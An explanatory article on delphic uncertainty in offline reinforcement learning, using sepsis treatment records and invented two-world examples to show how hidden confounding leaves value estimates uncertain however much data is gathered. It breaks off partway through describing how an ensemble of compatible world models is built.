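# Ensembles of world models and the uncertainty that more data cannot remove

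## Learning from logged decisions when something was not recorded

Delphic uncertainty is uncertainty about decisions that does not shrink as the dataset grows. It arises when someone uses a record of past decisions to find a better way of deciding, but the record leaves out something the original decision-makers knew. Several models can then fit the record equally well and still predict different results for the new way of deciding. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and proposed measuring this uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same data, by how much their predictions differ.

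The idea belongs to offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and outcomes, with no new trials. Much of the research uses intensive-care records, usually of patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much of either can do harm, and the right dose and timing are hard to judge. Hospitals have electronic records of thousands of past cases, which include blood pressure, laboratory results, doses, and whether the patient lived, but mostly leave out what the doctor noticed at the bedside.

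### Sepsis care as a reinforcement-learning problem

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set up the problem using records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. They divide each stay, called an *episode*, into four-hour blocks. The *state* summarizes what the record holds about the patient at a given block, using 47 items such as vital signs and test results. The *action* is the treatment over the next four hours, chosen from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Here it is zero until the last block, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

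A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *behaviour policy* is the rule, usually unknown, that produced the recorded decisions. In the intensive-care unit, it reflects many doctors' habits and judgements, and nobody wrote it down, so an analyst can at best estimate it.

The quantity that everything else turns on is the *value estimate*, or Q-value: the predicted total reward of taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. In symbols,

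$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a,\; \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, $r_t$ the reward $t$ blocks later, and $\gamma$ a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To get a feel for the scale, take a back-of-the-envelope figure from Gottesman and colleagues. They score survival as +100 and death as −100, with $\gamma = 0.95$, an average stay of 13 blocks and a mortality of 21%. The value of the doctors' own policy then comes to about $0.95^{13} \times (79 - 21) \approx 30$.

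### Why rare actions look better than they are

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. This is mostly impossible in medicine, since no clinician would try a half-trained policy on patients, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) suggests that learning from treatment histories may be the only option there. Learning from such records has a characteristic error, though. Many algorithms work backwards, estimating the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

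$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The problem comes from taking the maximum over estimated action values. Estimates for common actions are roughly right because they rest on many cases, but estimates for rare actions rest on few or none, so some are much too high and others much too low. The maximum picks out the ones that are too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the simplest example, a lookup table in which an action that never occurs in the data keeps its random initial value. If that value happens to be large, the maximum selects it.

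Neural networks instead fill the gaps by extrapolating, which is harder to notice and no safer. *SMAC* (2026) describes how an inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the preceding state, after which the policy shifts further towards the action that caused the error.

A program that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the fault *extrapolation error* and point out that with a fixed dataset nothing corrects it. In one of their tests, two programs learned to control a simulated hopping robot from identical data, which one of them collected as it learned. The other program did much worse in every trial.

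The same thing happens with sepsis. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on their records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, which makes little clinical sense. Most such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many still die. The records contain almost no cases in which doctors left them untreated, so there is too little data to correct an overestimate of the value of doing nothing. The usual countermeasure is *pessimism*, lowering value estimates where they are uncertain.

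### What the doctors knew

Those recommendations have another problem besides thin data. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found that learned policies lean against aggressive treatment, and they traced the bias to sicker patients receiving more treatment and also dying more often. Treatment and death are therefore correlated in the record whether or not the treatment helps, and the correlation would be just as strong if every treatment had thousands of recorded cases.

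Severity of illness is a *confounder* here, meaning a factor that influenced both the decision and its outcome. If the record includes severity, an analyst can compare severely ill patients on a high dose with equally ill patients on a low one. A *hidden confounder* is one that the record omits, so the analyst cannot make this kind of comparison. An unrecorded factor does not bias the comparison if it influenced only the doctor's choice or only the patient's outcome, though in the second case it makes the outcomes more variable.

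*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) notes that little of what clinicians learn by seeing and talking to patients reaches the electronic record. It also reports an example from an emergency physician, in which undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and so delay antibiotics, and heart failure also directly worsens the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes another example. Doctors withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, and if the record lacks that context, a policy learned from it may withdraw treatment from patients who should have continued to receive it.

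Most methods for evaluating policies from records assume that no hidden confounder exists, an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. Namkoong and colleagues remark that authors often leave it unstated, and that it almost always fails when the behaviour policy is unknown. No statistical test on the record can confirm it, so someone who knows the medicine has to judge whether the record includes all the important factors.

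Researchers write the situation down as a *contextual decision process* (in full, a contextual Markov decision process). It works as follows in the version that Pace and colleagues use:

1. At the start of each episode, chance draws a context $z$ from a distribution $\nu(z)$. The context stays fixed until the episode ends. For a sepsis patient it might be the undiagnosed heart failure.
2. In each block the doctor, who knows $z$ or some sign of it, picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_b(a \mid s, z)$. This is the behaviour policy.
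3. The reward and the next state depend on the state, the action and $z$.
4. The record keeps the states, actions and rewards. It drops $z$.

The task is then to find a good policy that chooses using $s$ alone, since whoever uses it will not have access to $z$. The context $z$ is fixed for each episode, but it can be a list of factors, one for each block, so the framework can to some extent accommodate patients whose condition changes by the hour.

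### A causal question

Fitting a model that predicts survival from state and treatment, then choosing the treatment with the best prediction, can lead to the wrong choice when doctors acted on something that was not recorded. In an invented example, half of a group of patients who look identical in the record are frail in a way that only the doctor at the bedside can see. Doctors give strong treatment to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones, and mild treatment to the rest.

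| Treatment | Survival, frail | Survival, robust | Survival among those who received it | Survival if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 90% | 66% | 75% |
| Mild | 50% | 85% | 78% | 67.5% |

Strong treatment is better for both frail and robust patients. Yet mild treatment is ahead by 12 percentage points in the record, because most of the patients who received it were robust. The analyst needs the values in the fifth column but has only those in the fourth.

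The two columns average the same survival rates with different weights:

$$\text{in the record:}\quad \sum_z P(\text{survive} \mid a, z)\,P(z \mid a)$$

$$\text{under a new policy:}\quad \sum_z P(\text{survive} \mid a, z)\,\nu(z)$$

The weights $P(z \mid a)$ in the first line come from the doctors' habits. Frail patients make up 80% of those on strong treatment because doctors chose it for them. A policy that cannot take frailty into account gives either treatment to frail and robust patients in their natural proportions, here half and half. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) makes the same point with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow runs from the context to the action under the behaviour policy but not under the new one. The two policies therefore generate different distributions of cases, and a model fitted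 to cases from the behaviour policy describes the wrong system.

This is why evaluating a new policy is a causal question. The predictive model in the example is accurate, since 66% of the patients whom these doctors chose for strong treatment do survive. But it describes outcomes under the old way of deciding, and the analyst wants to know what would happen if someone decided differently. Levine and colleagues call this a counterfactual or "what if" query, and they place such queries at the core of offline reinforcement learning even when nothing is hidden. A million more records from the same doctors would make the 66% and the 78% more precise but would give no more information about the fifth column.

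### Ensembles and the usual two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning usually divides uncertainty into two kinds, and this case doesn't fit neatly into either. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in outcomes, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss, which nobody can predict at better than even odds, and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may also have even odds of guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary. In intensive care, the uncertainty is aleatoric if two patients alike in every respect can receive the same dose and only one survives. It is epistemic if doctors don't know how patients fare on a dose because they have tried it only four times.

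Ensembles are a common way to estimate the epistemic part. The analyst trains several models on the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different random resample of the data, and measures how much their predictions differ. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are thin, because there each one extrapolates in its own way. Each model can also predict a range of outcomes instead of a single number, and the width of that range estimates the aleatoric part.

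The doubt about the fifth column comes from a lack of knowledge, since seeing which patients were frail would remove it. But many authors define epistemic uncertainty more narrowly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) quotes the field's most-cited definition, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The doubt here does not fit that definition, because more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

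Hüllermeier and Waegeman question what "reducible" means, because recording one extra feature can remove uncertainty that looked like pure chance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) holds that the word makes sense only relative to a stated resource, such as more cases or more measurements per case. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that shrinks only with data from a different source. Uncertainty caused by a hidden confounder belongs in the second part.

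An ordinary ensemble would not detect this problem. With enough records, every member would predict 66% for strong treatment and 78% for mild, and the near-zero spread would make these estimates look reliable.

### "Delphic", and two meanings of "world model"

Pace and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Google Research, set out to fill that gap in a paper first posted in June 2023 and published in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Offline reinforcement learning already had ways to handle errors from chance and from limited data. Earlier work on hidden confounders had mostly assumed extra information from which to recover the hidden factor, such as a recorded stand-in for it or the chance to experiment. Pace and colleagues wanted to measure the uncertainty when neither is available. They called it "delphic", meaning "ambiguous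 and opaque", after the oracle at Delphi, whose answers were famous for supporting more than one reading.

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a world model is often a predictor of the next state. Given the patient's condition and the dose, it forecasts the condition four hours later, and a program can use it to plan or to generate artificial training data. In the work on delphic uncertainty, the ensemble consists of world models in a different sense. Each is a fitted account of the hidden factor, the behaviour policy and the outcomes together. It therefore describes how the recorded data arose, including how common frailty is, how strongly doctors responded to it, and how much it changed survival. A world model that reproduces the distribution of the recorded data exactly is a *compatible world*, and delphic uncertainty is the variance of a value estimate across compatible worlds.

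## Why disagreement between models can survive unlimited data

A world model is compatible if it assigns every possible patient record the same probability as the process that really produced the data. To state this exactly, Pace and colleagues write out the probability of a *trajectory* $\tau$, the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode:

$$P_{\pi_b}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\left[\rho_0(s_0\mid z)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t,z)\,P_r(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,z)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\right]$$

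The factors inside the brackets describe one patient's stay. For a frail patient, $\rho_0(s_0\mid z)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s_0$, perhaps with low blood pressure. In each block, $\pi_b$ is the probability that the doctor gives a frail patient in that state the treatment on record, $P_r$ is the probability of the recorded reward, and $T$ is the probability of moving to the next recorded state. Multiplying all of these, up to the last block $H$, gives the probability of the whole record for a frail patient. A similar product gives the probability of the same record for a robust patient. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}$ stands for the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how common each kind of patient is, and only this average appears in the data.

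A compatible world is any combination that makes the formula give the right probability for every trajectory, where a combination consists of the possible contexts, how common each one is, and the four probabilities inside the brackets. The number of contexts can vary, so one world can have two kinds of patient, another sixteen, and another only one, which means it has no hidden factor.

To work out what a new policy would achieve, an analyst takes a world, replaces its behaviour policy $\pi_b(a\mid s,z)$ with a rule $\tilde\pi(a\mid s)$ that ignores the context, and leaves the other ingredients alone. This changes the average, so two worlds with quite different ingredients can have the same average under the doctors' policy but need not still match after the replacement.

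The definition refers to the exact distribution of the data, which only an unlimited number of patients would reveal, so sampling error does not affect it. The length of the episodes does matter, because the context stays fixed throughout a stay and can create correlations between days. If patients who received a high dose on Monday are more likely to receive one on Tuesday, even among patients in the same recorded state, then a world with only one kind of patient cannot be right. Such correlations rule out some worlds but usually leave many others possible.

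### Two worlds with the same data

This invented example has the same structure as an illustration by Pace and colleagues. Doctors make a single decision in each stay, between treatments A and B, and choose each half the time. The patients all look alike in the record. A succeeds in 60% of the patients who receive it, and B in 50%.

World 1 has no hidden factor. Doctors might as well be tossing a coin, and A is simply the better treatment.

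In World 2, half the patients are "responsive" and half are "resistant", and doctors can tell them apart at the bedside. Treatment A works fairly well in responsive patients and badly in resistant ones, so doctors mostly give it to the responsive ones.

| | World 1, all patients | World 2, responsive | World 2, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the doctor chooses A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
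| Probability that A succeeds | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Probability that B succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A record in this example can only take four forms: A and success, A and failure, B and success, B and failure. In World 1 their probabilities are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. In World 2 they take a little more work:

$$P(\text{A, success}) = 0.5\times0.9\times0.65 + 0.5\times0.1\times0.15 = 0.2925 + 0.0075 = 0.30$$

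$$P(\text{A, failure}) = 0.5\times0.9\times0.35 + 0.5\times0.1\times0.85 = 0.1575 + 0.0425 = 0.20$$

Half of all patients receive B, and it succeeds half the time in either kind of patient, so its two probabilities are again 0.25 each and the two worlds produce identical data.

Now suppose a hospital gives A to everyone. In World 1 the success rate is 0.6. In World 2 it is

$$0.5\times0.65 + 0.5\times0.15 = 0.40$$

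The recorded 60% in World 2 came from a group in which nine out of ten patients were responsive, a proportion that no longer holds when everyone receives A. Giving everyone B yields 0.5 in both worlds. So the best single treatment is A in World 1 and B in World 2.

Even a program that copies how often the doctors chose each treatment can do worse than they did. It would choose A at random with probability 0.5. The doctors' success rate is 0.55 in both worlds. The program also reaches 0.55 in World 1, but only 0.45 in World 2, where the doctors did well by matching treatment to patient. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, makes the same point about programs that learn by imitating human demonstrators. Such a program can reproduce exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action and still lose the link between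 the action and what the demonstrator saw.

Yu also proves that environments in which actions have different effects can produce identical data, using two environments without noise. A hidden coin toss $Z$ comes up 0 or 1, and the demonstrator always picks the action equal to $Z$. The outcome equals the action in the first environment and $Z$ in the second. Since the action always matches $Z$, both environments produce the same recorded pairs of actions and outcomes. But if someone forces action 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment and is 1 only half the time in the second.

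The same proof covers a case with no hidden factor, in which the demonstrator never tries one of the actions. Two environments can then differ in what that action does without affecting the data. The definition of a compatible world also lets worlds disagree about untried actions. Pace and colleagues intend delphic uncertainty to measure hidden confounding and mention gaps in coverage as a separate problem, but taken literally, their definition includes both. In the two-world example, each action is given to half the patients, so the disagreement about A comes from confounding alone.

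Yu measures the loss by *regret*, the shortfall from the best available choice, and the same calculation works here. Suppose a program that has learned from the record gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Its regret is $0.1(1-p)$ in World 1 and $0.1p$ in World 2. It has to use the same $p$ in both worlds because the data are the same, and whatever $p$ it uses, one of the two figures is at least 0.05. So no algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.05 in both worlds, however many records it has. In Yu's version, which uses an untried action with outcomes further apart, the unavoidable regret is 0.25.

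### Why the odds never move

A Bayesian analyst begins with prior probabilities for the two worlds and revises them as data come in. The rule for revising them is

$$\frac{P(\text{World 1}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{World 2}\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid \text{World 1})}{P(\text{data}\mid \text{World 2})}\times\frac{P(\text{World 1})}{P(\text{World 2})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the data are in each world. Suppose the record contains $a$ patients with A and success, $b$ with A and failure, $c$ with B and success, and $d$ with B and failure. Then the ratio is

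$$\frac{0.30^{a}\;0.20^{b}\;0.25^{c}\;0.25^{d}}{0.30^{a}\;0.20^{b}\;0.25^{c}\;0.25^{d}} = 1$$

The likelihood ratio equals 1 for any counts, so the data leave the odds unchanged. After a million patients, an analyst who started at 9 to 1 in favour of World 1 is still at 9 to 1, and a colleague who started at 9 to 1 in favour of World 2 hasn't moved either. Two Bayesians with different priors normally come to agree as the data accumulate, but these two never will.

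A third world, in which A succeeds in 55% of the patients on record instead of the true 60%, is not compatible with the data. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio against it grows by about 0.0025 per patient on average, so the odds against it are roughly 13 to 1 after a thousand patients and typically in the billions after ten thousand.

Some worlds fall between these cases and are almost compatible. If a world's recorded success rate for A were off by only a tenth of a percentage point, reaching odds of 20 to 1 against that world would take around three million patients, so it would be effectively compatible at any realistic sample size.

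García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, describe this kind of gradual failure in a simple regression. An outcome $Y$ depends on a measured quantity $X$ through

$$Y = \beta X + K(X-\mu) + \text{noise}$$

where $\beta$ is the causal effect, $K$ is the contribution of the hidden confounder, and $\mu$ is the average of $X$. If $\mu$ is zero, the first two terms merge into $(\beta+K)X$, and infinitely many pairs of $\beta$ and $K$ fit equally well. If $\mu$ is far from zero, the data can separate them. As $\mu$ gets closer to zero, the *posterior* (the analyst's probabilities after seeing the data) depends less and less on the data and more and more on the prior. There is no sharp line at which the estimate fails.

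### What the data settle and what the prior settles

Two worlds are enough to make the point, but there are infinitely many others. It helps to split the success rate of A under a policy of giving A to everyone into two parts. Half of the patients received A from their doctors, and A succeeded in 60% of them. The other half received B, and nobody knows how A would have done in those same patients. Call that unknown rate $q$. Then

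$$P(\text{success if everyone receives A}) = 0.5\times0.6 + 0.5\times q = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

In World 1, $q$ is 0.6, because the patients on B are no different from the others. In World 2, it is 0.2, because 90% of the patients on B are resistant. The records can never show what A would have done for a patient who received B, so more records provide no information about $q$. As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, the success rate of A goes from 0.3 to 0.8, and some methods report this range instead of putting a prior on $q$.

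Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, works out what happens to Bayesian analysis in such cases. The idea is to rewrite the model in terms of two sets of parameters, $\phi$ and $\psi$, so that the distribution of the data depends on $\phi$ alone. Here $\phi$ consists of the share of patients on each treatment and the two recorded success rates, and $\psi$ is $q$. As the sample grows:

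- the posterior for $\phi$ closes in on the true value, as in any ordinary problem;
- the posterior for $\psi$ given $\phi$ is the same as the prior for $\psi$ given $\phi$, at every sample size.

The likelihood ratio of 1 is a special case of this, since both worlds have the same $\phi$ and differ only in $\psi$.

The data still help to answer the question. Before seeing any records, an analyst may think the success rate of A could be anything from 0 to 1. The records narrow that range to between 0.3 and 0.8. If doctors had given A to 90% of patients, with the same 60% success, the range would be only 0.54 to 0.64. Gustafson found in earlier work that the limiting posteriors in models of this kind were generally narrower than people might expect, given the common view that statistical inference is useless without identification. But the data narrow the range only up to a point, which depends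 on the case.

Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote a well-known 1971 remark by Dennis Lindley that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is true in the sense that Bayes's rule always returns an answer if the prior probabilities add up to 1. An analyst who puts equal probability on every value of $q$ will get a definite posterior for A, spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. But the even spread within that range comes from the prior, and more data would not change it. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) concludes that in the limit the data only locate the region of possible values, and the prior determines everything within it.

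Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that, as a result, the usual Bayesian interval in large samples leaves out part of the set of values compatible with the data. With the even posterior just described, a 95% interval leaves out 5% of the range from 0.3 to 0.8, although nothing in the data counts against those values. Non-Bayesian confidence intervals instead extend slightly beyond the range to allow for sampling error at its edges.

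A recent formula lets one see the two kinds of uncertainty side by side. Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion*, model two curves. One gives the average outcome among patients with features $x$ who received a treatment in ordinary care. The other gives the average outcome if all patients with those features received it. Hidden confounding pulls the curves apart. The analyst chooses a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the correlation between the curves before any data come in, with 1 meaning no confounding. Given only records from ordinary care, the variance of the causal curve at $x$ is

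$$(1-\rho^2)\,k + \rho^2\,V_o$$

where $k$ is the variance before any data, and $V_o$ is the remaining uncertainty about the curve for ordinary care. More patients reduce $V_o$, in their main setup all the way to zero, but they do nothing to $(1-\rho^2)k$. With $k=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the variance can never fall below 0.19.

Dimitriou and colleagues tried this on 5,000 simulated patients, with a hidden confounder and a treatment that raised the outcome. The 95% interval for the average effect excluded zero only when $\rho$ was above about 0.96. An analyst could have concluded that the treatment had an effect only by assuming almost no confounding, and the data could not have justified that assumption.

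Even unlimited data may not reveal whether a hidden factor exists. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) examines a closely related question, in which an analyst gives some prior weight to a model with a convenient restriction, such as "no hidden confounder", and the rest to a model without it. Each model is now a whole family of worlds. The data can shift the weights because one family may have given a recorded success rate near 60% a higher prior probability than the other did. But when both families can produce the observed distribution exactly, this shift normally does not keep growing with the sample. In some of the cases studied, the weight on the restriction falls to zero, but in others it settles between 0 and 1, and then no amount of data can fully confirm or refute the restriction.

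### Splitting the variance into three parts

Delphic uncertainty is one part of a larger total. Pace and colleagues divide the variance of a value estimate into aleatoric, epistemic and delphic terms, using "epistemic" in its narrow sense of uncertainty that more data removes. In this calculation $Q$ is a random quantity. For a single decision, it can be read as the result for one future patient, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three things make it uncertain: which world $w$ is the true one, what the exact parameters $\theta_w$ of the value model are in that world, and how chance turns out for this patient. The theorem is:

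$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta_w}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid\theta_w,w)\mid w\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta_w}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta_w,w]\mid w\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}\Big] + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta_w}\big[\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta_w,w]\mid w\big]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}$$

It looks worse than it is. The proof applies one standard fact twice. The *law of total variance* holds that for any two random quantities $X$ and $Y$,

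$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid Y)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y])$$

For example, the variance of pupils' heights in a school is the average variance within its classes plus the variance of the class averages. To see why, write out the two terms on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X\mid Y)] = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]^2\big]$$

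$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]^2\big] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2$$

When one adds them, the middle pieces cancel and leave $\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}[X]^2$, which is the variance of $X$.

If the worlds are the classes, the variance of $Q$ is the average variance within a world plus the variance of the worlds' averages. The second term is the delphic one. Applying the law again within each world, with the parameters $\theta_w$ as the classes, splits the variance there into the average chance variation, which is aleatoric, and the variation from not knowing the parameters exactly, which is epistemic.

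For treatment A in the two-world example, with a prior weight of one half on each world, the terms are easy to compute.

An outcome that succeeds with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ in World 1 and $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ in World 2, so the aleatoric variance, which is the average of the two, is 0.24.

The epistemic uncertainty is the sampling variance of the estimated success rate, which is about $0.24/n$ with $n$ recorded patients on A. The variance is the same in World 2 if we hold fixed the gap of 0.2 between the recorded rate and the rate when everyone receives A.

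The two worlds predict 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is 0.5, and each is 0.1 away from it, so the delphic variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

| Recorded patients on A | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2,400 | 0.2399 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.25 in every row because the outcome has an overall probability of one half. This fixed total is also why the aleatoric figure is slightly below 0.24 in small samples. At 24 patients, sampling error and delphic uncertainty are equally large. With a hundred times as many patients, the sampling error becomes negligible but the delphic term does not change. For B, the delphic term is zero because both worlds predict 0.5.

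For choosing a policy, the delphic variance of 0.01 matters far more than the chance variance of 0.24, because chance variation mostly averages out over many patients. For the success rate among the next thousand patients on A, the chance variance is $0.24/1000$, or 0.00024. A mistake about which world is true affects all thousand patients in the same direction, so the delphic variance remains 0.01, about forty times larger. That is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the same size as the recorded advantage of A over B.

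Some of what the table counts as chance also depends on the hidden factor. In World 2, responsive and resistant patients have different average outcomes on A, and this difference accounts for 0.0625 of the 0.24. If doctors recorded each patient's type, that part would no longer be chance. In World 1 there is no such type to record, so the whole 0.24 is irreducible. The aleatoric term therefore means something different in each world, although its value is the same.

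Pace and colleagues check the formula against three extreme cases, each of which leaves a single term:

1. With unlimited data and no confounding, the parameters and the world are both settled. Only chance remains, and the uncertainty is all aleatoric.
2. With limited data, no randomness in the outcomes and only one compatible world, the uncertainty is all epistemic. More data would remove it.
3. With unlimited data and no randomness in the outcomes, but several compatible worlds, only the delphic term remains.

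Yu's pair of environments comes close to the third case. The data are unlimited, and the action and the hidden coin together determine the outcome. Forcing action 1 gives an average outcome of 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so with equal weights the delphic variance is 0.0625. The match is imperfect because an analyst who can't see the coin would still count its effect on a single outcome as chance.

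The formula treats each action separately, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of actions changes between worlds. If A and B both did 20 points worse in World 2 than in World 1 when everyone received them, each would have a delphic variance of 0.01, yet A would still be better than B in both worlds. A large delphic variance suggests that a value estimate is unreliable, but whether the ranking of actions is also unreliable depends on how their values vary together across worlds.

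### How the figure depends on the prior

The 0.01 in the table came from giving each world a weight of one half, and the data gave no reason to choose that weight. In general, if World 1 has weight $u$, the delphic variance of A is

$$u(1-u)\times(0.6-0.4)^2 = 0.04\,u(1-u)$$

| Prior weight on World 1 | Expected success rate of A | Delphic variance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.0036 |
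| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.0036 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 0.0004 |

With the same unlimited data, an analyst who assigns one world a probability of 0.9 reports about a third as much delphic uncertainty as one who assigns it 0.5. Analysts who assign it 0.9 and 0.1 report the same amount of uncertainty but would choose opposite treatments, since treatment B succeeds half the time in either world.

The delphic variance also depends on which worlds the analyst includes. If every value of $q$ is allowed and equally likely, the success rate of A is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, and its variance is about 0.021, double the earlier figure for two equally weighted worlds. Putting half the weight on each end of the range gives 0.0625, the most that any prior can produce, while putting all the weight on one value gives zero. The same record is therefore consistent with any delphic variance from 0 to 0.0625.

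Giving every world equal weight doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on how the analyst lists the worlds. Suppose they add a World 3, which has the same structure as World 2 and in which doctors choose A for 80% of the responsive patients and 20% of the resistant ones. With success rates of about 0.73 and 0.07 for these two groups, World 3 matches the data and also predicts 0.4 if everyone receives A. The range of predictions stays the same, but World 1 now has a weight of one third, and the delphic variance falls from 0.01 to about 0.0089.

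The data can still affect how the posterior weights the values inside the range. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) examines this in a randomized trial where some people ignore their assignment. Some always take the treatment and others never do, so nobody sees how it would have worked in those who never take it. The problem is much like that of $q$. The data fix a range for the average effect, but they also reveal how many people there are of each type, and the posterior inside the range depends on those numbers. Two populations can have the same range, from 0.3 to 0.7, while one has a posterior more concentrated in the middle.

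So the weighting is not entirely determined in advance, but the data contributed little to it. Gustafson scored each posterior by its height at the true value, and using everything in the data raised this by about 2.4% compared with using the range alone. In another example, about genes and environmental exposure, the gain was negligible. Careful use of the prior helped much more, raising the height in the trial example by about 15% compared with cutting the original prior off at the ends of the range. But Gustafson drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used, so these gains are not guaranteed when the prior is badly chosen.

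The size of the delphic variance therefore depends on both the data and someone's judgement about which hidden factors are plausible, so it is not objective in the way a recorded success rate is. Whether it can be above zero depends only on the data and the permitted worlds. If all compatible worlds predict the same value, the value is identified and the delphic variance is zero under every prior. If they don't, some priors make it positive. The judgement about hidden factors can be well founded. For example, an intensive-care specialist may have strong reasons to think that doctors rarely see anything that would let them predict who responds to A, and would then have good grounds for putting a weight of 0.9 on World 1. Even so, reporting the figure of 0.0036 without the 0.9 would be misleading.

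Statisticians working on these models mostly recommend stating the judgement openly. Moon and Schorfheide advise reporting the set of compatible values and the prior within it alongside any Bayesian interval. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to such analyses, suggests taking plausible values from published research or from people who know the subject, and repeating the calculation over a grid of them. Dimitriou and colleagues would report the result for every value of $\rho$ and the *tipping point* at which the conclusion changes. In the two-world example, the tipping point is a weight of one half on World 1. A has the higher expected success rate above that weight, and B does below it. A doctor can more easily argue about whether World 1 is more likely than not than about a variance of 0.01.

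The theorem does not specify the weights. Pace and colleagues require only "some distribution over worlds", and the decomposition holds for any such distribution. When an ensemble stands in for the full set of compatible worlds, the weights come from how its members were chosen and trained.

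## How an ensemble of compatible world models is built

Nobody can list every compatible world, so Pace and colleagues train a few neural networks and treat each one as a sample from those worlds. The main difference from an ordinary ensemble is that the networks also take an invented context for each patient as input.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes an ordinary ensemble of world models. It trains 128 networks from different random starting points to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then keeps those that predict best on held-out data. These networks cannot represent that doctors picked patients for a reason, so with enough data they all end up predicting the recorded success rates.

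### Three networks and a latent context

A world model in the construction of Pace and colleagues has three parts.

1. The *encoder* takes the whole record of one stay and outputs a probability distribution over the context $z$. The context is a list of between 1 and 16 numbers, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.
2. The policy network takes the state and the context and outputs a probability for each action. It is the world's account of how doctors decided.
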